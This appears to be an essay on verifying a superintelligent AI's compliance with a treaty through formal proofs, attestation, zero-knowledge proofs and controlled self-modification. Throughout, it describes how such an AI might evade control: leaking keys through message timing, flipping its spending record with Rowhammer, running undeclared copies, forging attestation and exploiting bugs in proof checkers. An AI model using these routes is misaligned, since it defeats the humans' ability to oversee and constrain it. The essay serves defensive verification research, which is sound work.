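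The proof of seL4 covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the hardware, the code that starts the kernel, the management of the processor's caches, and about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code among the things people still have to trust. They also have to trust that devices that can write directly to memory, such as disk controllers, won't overwrite the kernel. The developers consider these assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than the proof itself. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) adds that a microkernel leaves complicated jobs such as memory management to other programs, which the proof doesn't cover.

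A proof about C code is only useful if the compiler translates the code correctly. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, written in Rocq, that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source code allows. According to the CompCert project, the proof stops before the last stage, where ordinary tools turn the assembly code into an executable file. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines the parts without a proof for errors. In one variant of CompCert, the code that prints instructions as text wrote "and" where the compiler had correctly chosen "nand", which gives the opposite result. The resulting program was wrong even though every theorem about the compiler was still true.

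The seL4 developers check the compiler's output instead. For some processors, an automatic tool proves that the machine code does the same as the C code, so the developers can use an ordinary compiler. They could not simply have combined their proof with CompCert's because, as *Compiling seL4 with CompCert* explains, the two proofs use different logics and may interpret C differently.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, avoid this problem by working with the bytes the compiler produces. They worked on xv6, a small Unix-like system used for teaching, and had Claude write most of the proof. Their theorem starts from the exact contents of memory when the power comes on and covers every possible run on a model of an eight-core computer. They don't have to trust the compiler, because the proof would fail if the compiler had inserted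 anything that broke the theorem.

| System | What the proof covers | Lines of proof and definitions | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Translation from C to assembly code | 42,000 | About 3 person-years |
| seL4 | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| xv6 | 8,725 machine instructions | 1.6 million | 102 days, with AI agents |

The CompCert figures come from *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The xv6 result suggests that AI has made this kind of proof practical. It applies the approach of Appel's foundational proofs to a whole operating system. This approach would suit a treaty well, because humans could demand a single proof about the exact bytes that will run.

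The xv6 theorem has gaps that would matter to negotiators. It limits what the system may print but doesn't require the system to print anything, so it could not support a term that the AI must eventually halt. It also doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another.

### Where the bugs were

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a programmer's April 2026 test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved in Lean. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. The programmer asked Claude to find faults, but first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not see that the code had a proof and give up. Claude ran 105,823,818 tests in about 19 hours and found no memory faults in the Lean code.

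It did find one in the Lean runtime. A 156-byte file can list one of its sections as 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes long. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, and the sum wraps round to 23, as in the spending-limit example. The runtime then sets aside 23 bytes of memory and tries to read the whole section into them, which can overwrite other data. The fault was in every version of Lean until then, so it affected other Lean programs too.

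Claude also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. The agents had not proved anything about this part. It accepted a file's stated length of several exabytes without checking it, and tried to allocate more memory than the computer had.

The string bug that Trail of Bits found in Lean was a similar mismatch. Given a request for one byte from a position far beyond the end of a text, the function's logical definition returns nothing, but the compiled version returned the entire text. A theorem that was true of the function's definition could therefore be false of the program people ran.

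Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested produced wrong code without warning at some point.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months examining three systems that keep data consistent across several servers (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Of the 16 bugs they found, 11 were in the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools, and two in the specifications.

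| Software | Bugs found in the proved part | Bugs found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2011 | No wrong code from its optimizer | Six that silently produced wrong code, and several others |
| Three distributed systems, 2017 | None in the protocols | 16 |
| lean-zip, 2026 | No memory faults | One in the runtime, one in the archive reader |

This is strong evidence that proofs prevent ordinary mistakes in the code they cover. It also suggests that an attacker would look for flaws in the code they don't cover and in the verification tools. In one of the distributed systems, a client could hide a second command inside a request for data, and the server would carry it out. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could make an incorrect program pass as verified. Fonseca and colleagues note that the faulty connecting parts usually have only a few hundred lines of code, which people can read.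 In a treaty, human reading would do the most good on these parts.

### A compiler that hides its own changes

In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack that reading source code can't reveal. An attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so the attacker also makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete the changes from the source code. The source code of both programs is now clean, but every new compiler carries the attack.

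The standard defence is to use another compiler that has nothing to do with the suspect one:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's clean source code with the unrelated compiler. The result is a new compiler, which should behave exactly as the source code describes.
2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and compiled itself from the same source code, the two files should be identical, because both come from that source code through compilers that should behave the same way. If the suspect compiler carries Thompson's attack, the files will differ. The test requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input, and it fails if the unrelated compiler carries the same attack.

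Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, so such compilers seem unlikely to make the same mistake by accident. But a superintelligence could sabotage both. The humans would do best to use a compiler from before the AI existed, kept on a medium that nobody can rewrite.

If the proof covers the exact bytes of the AI's program, people don't need this test for that program. They still need it for their own proof checker, unless they avoid relying on a compiler there too. Appel and colleagues made their checker small enough for people to examine in machine language.

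### What the processor does besides computing

A proof about machine code needs a description of the processor, and that description can be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official formal model of the RISC-V processor family. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor once omitted the size limit on a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce instructions that don't exist. The omission did no harm because the next tool rejected those instructions.

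A chip can also differ from a correct description. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give slightly wrong answers to some divisions. A manufacturer could add a hidden circuit, and a cosmic ray can change a bit in memory.

Programs can cause such changes deliberately. Appel's description of the processor assumes that reading from memory does not change it. In many memory chips, reading the same row thousands of times in quick succession can flip bits in neighboring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. A program could come with a valid proof that it never writes to the record of its own spending, and still change that record by repeatedly reading the rows next to it.

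The model also leaves out side channels, such as the timing of the AI's messages. Suppose a treaty term allows the AI 100 messages a day, and humans approve the text of each. If a listener can tell apart 1,000 possible sending times for each message, each message's timing carries about 10 bits, for a total of about 1,000 bits a day. At that rate, the AI would need about 22 million years to send out a terabyte of its weights, but less than a day to send a 256-bit key.

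The seL4 developers spent about three and a half person-years proving that their kernel doesn't leak secrets between programs. They had to change how the kernel divides time between programs so that the schedule would not depend on what the programs were doing. Even so, the proof doesn't cover leaks through timing. The developers say that such proofs can never be absolute, because they apply only to the leakage channels included in the model.

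Humans can close the channels they know about. They could release the AI's messages only at fixed times and send an empty message when there is nothing to say. They could also keep the machine in a shielded room with a constant power supply. But a superintelligence might discover an effect that no human has thought of, so it would be safer if the machine also held nothing worth leaking.

### Identifying the program that is running

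Suppose the humans are satisfied with the proof and with the layers below it. They still need to know that the AI's machine is running that program. The usual method is attestation, which works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the processor and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the processor computes a checksum of the program it loads.
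3. The humans send a random number that they have never used before.
4. The processor signs the checksum and the random number with its secret key.
5. The humans check the signature and compare the checksum with that of the proved program.

The random number prevents the AI from replaying an old answer. But the humans have to trust the manufacturer, and anyone who extracts the key can sign a false statement about any machine. In 2025, researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors using a device that cost less than $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory. They needed physical access to the machine, which a superintelligence that ran its own data centre would have.

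The checksum also describes the program only at the moment it loads. If a fault lets someone change the program in memory later, the signed checksum will still match. A proof that the program never changes its own code would help, but it would depend on all the layers below the program working correctly.

A simpler arrangement is for the humans to control how the machine starts. They could write the proved program onto a read-only chip, install it themselves and seal the machine. The AI could read the chip to confirm that it holds the agreed program. This only works for machines that the humans can physically reach.

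### Checking an output without seeing the program

The AI may withhold its program, perhaps because others could copy it. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The AI first publishes a commitment, a kind of checksum that fixes the program without disclosing it. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed program produces this output from this input. The humans don't need to trust the machine that ran the program, because an output that the committed program didn't produce would not have a valid proof.

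This kind of proof doesn't show that the program does what it should. For that, the AI would also have to prove, without revealing the program, that a proof checker accepts a formal proof that the committed program meets the specification. In 2024, researchers built a system that does this for Lean proofs, but only fairly small ones.

The main obstacle for large models is the amount of computation a proof takes. In 2024, the zkLLM system took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters, producing a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. A graphics processor can do the pass itself in about a second, so the proof took hundreds of times as long. At the same rate per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 19 hours. Methods and hardware have improved since, but proving every answer of a large model would still take a very large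 amount of computation.

The humans could instead ask for proofs of a random sample of the AI's answers, once it has committed to all of them. As with the sampling protocol of Chen and colleagues, this would catch frequent cheating but probably miss a single forbidden answer, so it suits a limit on total computation better than a ban on a catastrophic act. The full proving overhead applies only to the network. If the treaty relies on a small program that surrounds the network, the AI can prove every run of that program with far less computation.

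The software for these proofs can have faults too. OpenVM is a simulated computer that produces a proof of each program it runs. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe how their AI auditor found a critical fault in one of OpenVM's libraries. Programs use the library to check an equation that underlies many digital signatures. The prover supplies a helper number to speed up this check. The library didn't confirm that the number was of the right kind, so a dishonest prover could choose one that made any false equation appear true. In a treaty, the AI could have "proved" that a human had signed an order when nobody had.

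OpenVM's developers have fixed the fault, which was not in the proving system. General AI models had missed it in earlier scans and had reported several harmless details as serious. Chaliasos and Pham attribute this to how the parts depend on each other, and note that two parts can each be provably secure but insecure in combination. Many zero-knowledge systems also offer only computational soundness, which means they assume that a cheating prover can't solve certain hard problems, so a superintelligence might be able to cheat them.

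### Copies that nobody declared

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs only cover machines and answers that the humans know about. The AI could comply with every term on the declared machines while an unproved copy ran somewhere else. A formal proof can't rule this out, because the claim that no such copy is running is about every computer in the world.

Humans can leave no room for a second program on a declared machine by filling its spare memory with random data. If the machine has 1,000 gigabytes of memory and the proved program needs 600, they send 400 gigabytes. From time to time they ask for a checksum of the whole memory, mixed with a new random number, and allow only a few seconds for the answer. Random data can't be compressed, so the machine can only answer in time if it has kept all the data. The humans must also cut its network connection during the test, or it could fetch the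 data from elsewhere.

To find undeclared machines, humans need a list of the world's powerful processors. The list is easier to compile because only a few factories can make the most advanced chips and large data centres use a great deal of electricity. Humans could record each new chip at the factory, inspect data centres and look for unexplained power use. The proof-checking hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would leave an undeclared copy few places to run, but a copy that needed little computation could still run unnoticed on ordinary computers.

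Arms control has the same weakness. An inspector can confirm that a declared warhead is real, but this doesn't show that no others are hidden elsewhere. Treaties deal with that through inventories, inspections and intelligence work. An agreement with a superintelligence would depend on the same kinds of evidence, but the superintelligence may be better at hiding things than any state.

### An inspection device from the 1970s

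Nuclear inspectors have spent decades on a related problem. To confirm that a warhead is real, an inspector can measure its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about its design. Engineers therefore want a device that takes the measurement but shows only "pass" or "fail". The country that owns the warhead must be sure that the device doesn't leak the measurement, and the inspector must be sure that it has no hidden switch that makes it show "pass".

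*Vintage Verification* (Kütt and Glaser, 2017) explains why this is so hard. The other side may have almost unlimited resources and strong reasons to cheat, and it holds the device just before the measurement. The paper quotes a Russian expert who watched an American demonstration: "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it."

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser describe a device built around an Apple IIe and its 6502 processor. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, all of which enthusiasts have mapped, while modern processors have billions. Its designers in the 1970s also could not have known that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they are very unlikely to have built in a way to cheat.

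The device counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 groups and compares the counts with those from a reference warhead. For each group it computes

```
(measured count − reference count)² / reference count
```

and adds up the 12 results. If the reference count is 400 and the measured count is 440, that group adds 4 to the total. In their tests, Kütt and Glaser used a threshold of 100. They made 150 measurements of a radioactive source that matched the reference and 150 of a slightly different one, and the device told the two apart clearly. Each measurement takes two or three minutes, and the software takes up about 4,000 bytes.

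The demonstration used laboratory sources, not real warheads. Kütt and Glaser had also not yet confirmed that the chips were genuine. They proposed examining the chips with X-ray microscopes and replacing electronic memory with punched cards that people can read.

### A checker that humans and a superintelligence could both trust

Checking a formal proof is in one respect easier than inspecting a warhead, because nobody has to share a device if the AI is willing to publish the proof. The humans and the AI can each run the same checker on their own computers. If the humans falsely reported that a proof had failed, anyone else with a copy could expose them.

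The two sides need a shared device when something has to stay secret, or when they have to measure a real machine. For example, a device might read the program in the AI's machine and show only whether its checksum matches the agreed one. Following Kütt and Glaser, such a device should have:

- hardware simple enough for both sides to examine completely;
- parts that somebody made before either side could have planned to tamper with them;
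- software short enough to read as machine code, on a medium that can't change;
- a one-word result, released at a fixed time so that its timing carries no information;
- guards from both sides from the moment of assembly until the result appears.

The two sides could also collect 100 old processors, choose one at random for the device and take the others apart. If one of the 100 had a hidden circuit, the chance that it ended up in the device would be 1%.

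The 6502 is too slow to check large amounts of data. If it computed checksums at a kilobyte a second, a one-megabyte program would take about 17 minutes, but a terabyte of weights would take more than 30 years. This is another reason to rely on a small proved program around the network. The device would also have to read the memory directly, because a compromised machine could send it the right bytes while running different ones.

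A 6502 also can't check large proofs. The checker con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory for the Riemann proof, and a 6502 can address only 64 kilobytes. Even with enough memory, a 6502 would need more than a year to run the same number of cycles, and it does far less in each cycle than a modern processor. The AI could supply a short proof that con-leche had accepted the long one, but most methods for making proofs that short also offer only computational soundness. The humans might do better to use somewhat newer processors, from several manufacturers and all made before capable AI, and accept that nobody can inspect every transistor.

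Old hardware protects the humans against a planned trap, but not against an accidental flaw that nobody has noticed in 50 years. A superintelligence could study the published design of the 6502 for an input that makes it misbehave. The humans can make this harder by accepting only inputs in a fixed, simple format and by running the same check on processors with unrelated designs. They can't rule out such an attack, because the AI may understand the device better than anyone who built it.

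## Keeping the proof valid when the system changes itself

A formal proof applies to one fixed program, and a superintelligence will have reasons to change its program. It may repair a fault, learn from experience or build a successor that works quite differently. Whether the old proof still holds depends on what it changed.

An AI can often learn without needing a new proof. A proof about the software around a network holds for every possible set of weights, so it stays valid however often the AI retrains the network. The AI needs a new proof when it changes the surrounding software, or when it changes weights that the old proof relied on.

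An agreement could deal with such changes in two ways. Under outside approval, the humans' checker must accept a proof about each new version before that version runs. Under self-approval, the humans check one proof at the start that the AI will only adopt versions it has itself proved compliant. Self-approval would spare the humans all later checking, and the AI could improve as fast as it found proofs.

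### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for self-approval comes from Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine starts with one routine that deals with the outside world and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms describing its hardware, its own program, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, a formula that scores how well the machine does. It improves itself as follows:

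1. The search routine proposes a rewrite of the program and builds a proof about it. It can only add axioms or apply rules of logic to earlier lines, so no invalid step can enter the proof.
2. It looks for a proof that making this rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program alone.
3. If it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the search routine.

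While the machine keeps its current program, it continues searching for a better rewrite, so it accepts a small improvement only if it can prove that waiting for a better one isn't worthwhile. Under a treaty, it would have to prove that a rewrite is compliant as well as useful, or it might drop a treaty term that lowered its score.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. Later systems have mostly replaced the proofs with tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that perform well. Of the 45 self-improving systems that *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveys, 69% measure improvement against a fixed target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key.

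### Löb's theorem and the obstacle to self-approval

Suppose an AI reasons in a formal theory T, such as standard set theory, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem, which lets two programs secure each other's cooperation by proof, then reads:

```
if    T proves  ( □P → P )
then  T proves  P
```

It seems harmless for T to prove "if T proves P, then P is true". But according to the theorem, T can only prove this about claims that it can prove anyway. The reason is Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency:

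1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. Add the assumption that P is false. The extended theory then proves that T does not prove P.
3. If T does not prove P, adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. The extended theory has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the extended theory must be inconsistent.
5. Since assuming that P is false leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this to an AI that builds successors very similar to itself, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose the AI takes an action only after proving in T that it is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule:

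```
known from the code   if the successor does b, then T proves "b is safe"
to be proved          if the successor does b, then b is safe
missing step          if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe
```

The missing step has the form □P → P, so T can only prove it for actions that T already proves safe. If T could prove it for every action, T would prove every action safe. The AI therefore can't approve the successor merely because the successor will prove its own actions safe. The AI would have to examine those actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can think of things the AI can't.

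This doesn't rule out every successor. If every payment the successor makes must pass the test `cost ≤ L − spent`, T can prove that the successor stays within the limit, whatever the successor believes or proves. The obstacle arises only when safety depends on the successor's later proofs.

An AI that keeps to its rule will get stuck but stay safe. It would be dangerous to get it unstuck by adding an axiom that everything its theory proves is true, where the theory includes the new axiom. By Löb's theorem, the expanded theory would prove every statement, so the AI could approve any successor.

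### Partial solutions and what they cost

One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. A theory T can't prove its own consistency, but adding its consistency as an assumption creates a stronger theory. This stronger theory proves that every "never" claim provable in T is true, so an AI that uses it can approve a successor that reasons in T. That successor needs an even weaker theory for its own successor, so an AI that starts with ten such assumptions runs out after ten handovers.

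Another approach weakens the reasoning itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three common rules about knowledge that together lead to Löb's theorem once an agent can form sentences about itself:

- an agent that knows A and "A implies B" also knows B;
- an agent that knows something knows that it knows it;
- an agent knows every theorem of its logic.

The paper offers two logics that avoid the obstacle, but any such logic must lose some of this reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces truth with a weaker notion, "assertible". This works much better if the successor is allowed only to think, not act, which could mean letting the AI rewrite only certain parts of its code.

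Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It assumes that a theory can confirm a proof with a second proof whose length grows only in proportion to the first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) weakens this assumption, showing that the theorem still holds if the second proof's length grows as any fixed power of the first's.

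*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. With this approach, errors accumulate over many approvals, just as they do with an imperfect model of the world. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires the chances of wrongly accepting a version to have a finite sum however long the process continues, which rules out a constant error rate. It also requires the chances of accepting good versions to add up without limit.

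Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to study agents that maximize expected utility. It shows that under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One result covers an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation, which no powerful system could do in practice. Another covers an agent that decides case by case, but it assumes that the agent's separate decisions fit together well. The paper calls this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and describes its results as sketches. Even a finished version would not be enough for a treaty, because an agent with bad aims and no wish to change might keep them.

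### Why an outside checker avoids much of the obstacle

People who use an outside checker already assume that its theory is consistent, and they don't ask the AI to prove it. They can even install the checker in the AI's machine and let it approve updates while nobody is present. Each version would need a proof of two "never" claims:

- it never breaks a treaty term while it is running;
- it never hands over to a version unless the fixed checker has accepted that version's proof of these same two claims.

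The AI can prove both claims in T, because the claim about the handover is only that the program runs the checker and obeys the result. The humans supply the further claim that the checker is right. If T is consistent, its proofs of "never" claims are correct, so the first version complies and each compliant version hands over only to another compliant one.

The obstacle comes up again if the AI tries to change the checker's theory. An old checker can confirm that a new one follows the same rules, but it can't prove that those rules are consistent. This is why con-leche's soundness proof has to assume that set theory is consistent. People would have to approve any change of theory themselves.

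Some systems already prevent the AI from changing the program that checks its work. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents rewrite their own tools and methods, but a fixed program runs Lean and accepts or rejects each proof. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a self-improving system whose core safety properties passed machine checks at each of six further releases. Those checks covered only a bounded model of the system, so they give a weaker guarantee than a proof about the program itself.

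### Delay, volume and refused improvements

The AI doesn't have to stop while humans check an update, because the last approved version can keep running. Waiting does the most harm when the update repairs a fault that someone is already exploiting. The AI could get a simple fallback version approved in advance for such cases.

The volume of proofs may be a bigger problem. In October 2026, de Moura reported that one Lean project, on the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, had passed 50 million lines. If export size and checking time per line match those of the Riemann proof, its export would take up about 180 gigabytes, and con-leche would need about ten minutes to check it on 64 threads. Doing this once is manageable, but a treaty requires the check for every update.

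Suppose each version needs a billion-line proof, which con-leche would take a little over three hours to check, and the AI produces a new version every hour. The humans would need four large machines working around the clock. If they kept every proof, they would store about 86 terabytes a day. Rechecking a year's proofs after a bug would take 100 machines about 12 days.

De Moura wants more compact export files and external checkers that recheck only what has changed. Partial rechecking would help most with small updates, since a change to a basic definition may affect nearly every theorem. It also requires trusting the checker's record of earlier results, and an AI that could alter that record could pass off an unproved theorem as one already checked.

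The AI can also divide its program into modules, each with its own specification. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* describes AI agents that exchange such modules, so that an agent can install a new skill after a quick check without trusting the supplier. If a new planning module provably can't access the payment records, the proof about payments stays valid. But the humans still need a proof that the modules together keep the treaty terms.

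Outside approval also blocks some good updates. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. A treaty can still work if its checker refuses some good updates. The checker's task is also easier than the gate's, because it only has to confirm that the new version complies, not that it is better.

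Moser and colleagues show that if the gate uses only a limited test, a series of updates can raise the test score every time while true performance keeps falling. A proof against a fixed specification prevents this for whatever the specification covers. Anything it leaves out, such as the quality of the AI's advice, can still get worse with each update.

### Handing over without resetting the limits

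A new version may have a valid proof and still break the agreement if the proof assumes the wrong starting state. Suppose the old version has spent 0.6L of its limit L, and the proof about the new version assumes that `spent` and `total` both start at 0. The new version could then spend another L, for a total of 1.6L. Its proof has to start from the state that the old version leaves behind.

Copies cause the same trouble. If two successors each inherit the remaining 0.4L, the total can reach 1.4L. If the AI restores a backup from when it had spent only 0.1L, it gets 0.5L of its allowance back.

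Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, show that approving each successor separately can't prevent this. In their scheme, an indivisible step shuts out the old version and activates its successors, which share what is left of its permissions. Restoring an old version doesn't restore the permissions it has used, and no version may certify itself. The guarantees depend on complete, authentic records and on every action passing through the control system, so they wouldn't cover an undeclared copy.

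### When the humans change the specification or the checker

Amending the specification doesn't always require a new proof for each program already accepted. If the parties raise the limit from L to 2L, any program that obeyed the old limit also obeys the new one. The humans need only one short proof that the old specification implies the new one, and every program they accepted earlier remains acceptable.

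If the humans lower the spending limit from L to L/2, the old proofs no longer suffice. The AI could prepare for this by proving its program correct for every possible limit, so that a change alters only one number. But a program that has already spent 0.7L would be over the new limit as soon as it took effect, so the humans have to specify in the amendment what happens to it. They could let it finish essential work under the old limit, or stop its spending until the next period.

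Replacing a faulty checker doesn't change the specification, but proofs the old checker accepted may be invalid. The humans should first recheck the proof of the version now running. If the repaired checker rejects it, they can return to an older version whose proof passes, provided they carry over the current spending record.

They should then recheck the past versions, because one that passed only because of the bug may have done damage while it ran. Under outside approval, a bad version doesn't invalidate the proofs of later versions, since the humans' checker examined each one separately. The humans still have to inspect the data those versions inherited, because the bad version may have falsified its spending record. Under self-approval, a single bad version casts doubt on everything after it, because it approved its own successor.

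The checker's own soundness proof must also be updated when the checker changes. Lean's developers are simplifying the official kernel. According to de Moura, Breitner makes the same changes to con-leche and repairs its soundness proof, so that the changes don't introduce new holes. They expect to finish verifying lean4lean within the next few months. Because its code closely follows the official kernel's, that proof is also useful for checking the official design.

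### Are self-improving systems unverifiable?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The main theorem is that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether a safety property will survive the program's next self-modification. The theorem assumes that the method of self-modification turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

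The theorem is correct, but its assumptions don't hold for an AI under outside approval. If the checker is sound and the AI may only switch to versions with an accepted proof, the AI never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. The humans also don't need an answer for every program. As Pérez-Acle points out, a gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

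The broader conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose a program's only rule is to answer with even numbers, and version n always answers 2n. Its behaviour changes with every version and never settles, but a one-line proof shows that every version follows the rule. A more useful system could keep a small guard, itself proved correct, fixed while everything behind it changed.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a system can deceive any verifier that examines only a finite sample of its behaviour. This is a strong argument against relying on tests at each update, but a proof about the code isn't limited to a sample. A further result, that adding more supervisors never ends the problem, assumes that each supervisor also modifies itself, which a fixed checker does not do.

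The paper accepts that people can certify a single fixed version of a system, and it treats proof-carrying code as a way to recertify the system after each change. It objects that nothing guarantees the recertification is correct, but a sound checker guarantees this for every version it accepts. The paper is right that a system which starts running each new version before the checker finishes will act without a certificate in the meantime. An agreement should therefore forbid the AI to run a new version until the checker has accepted its proof.
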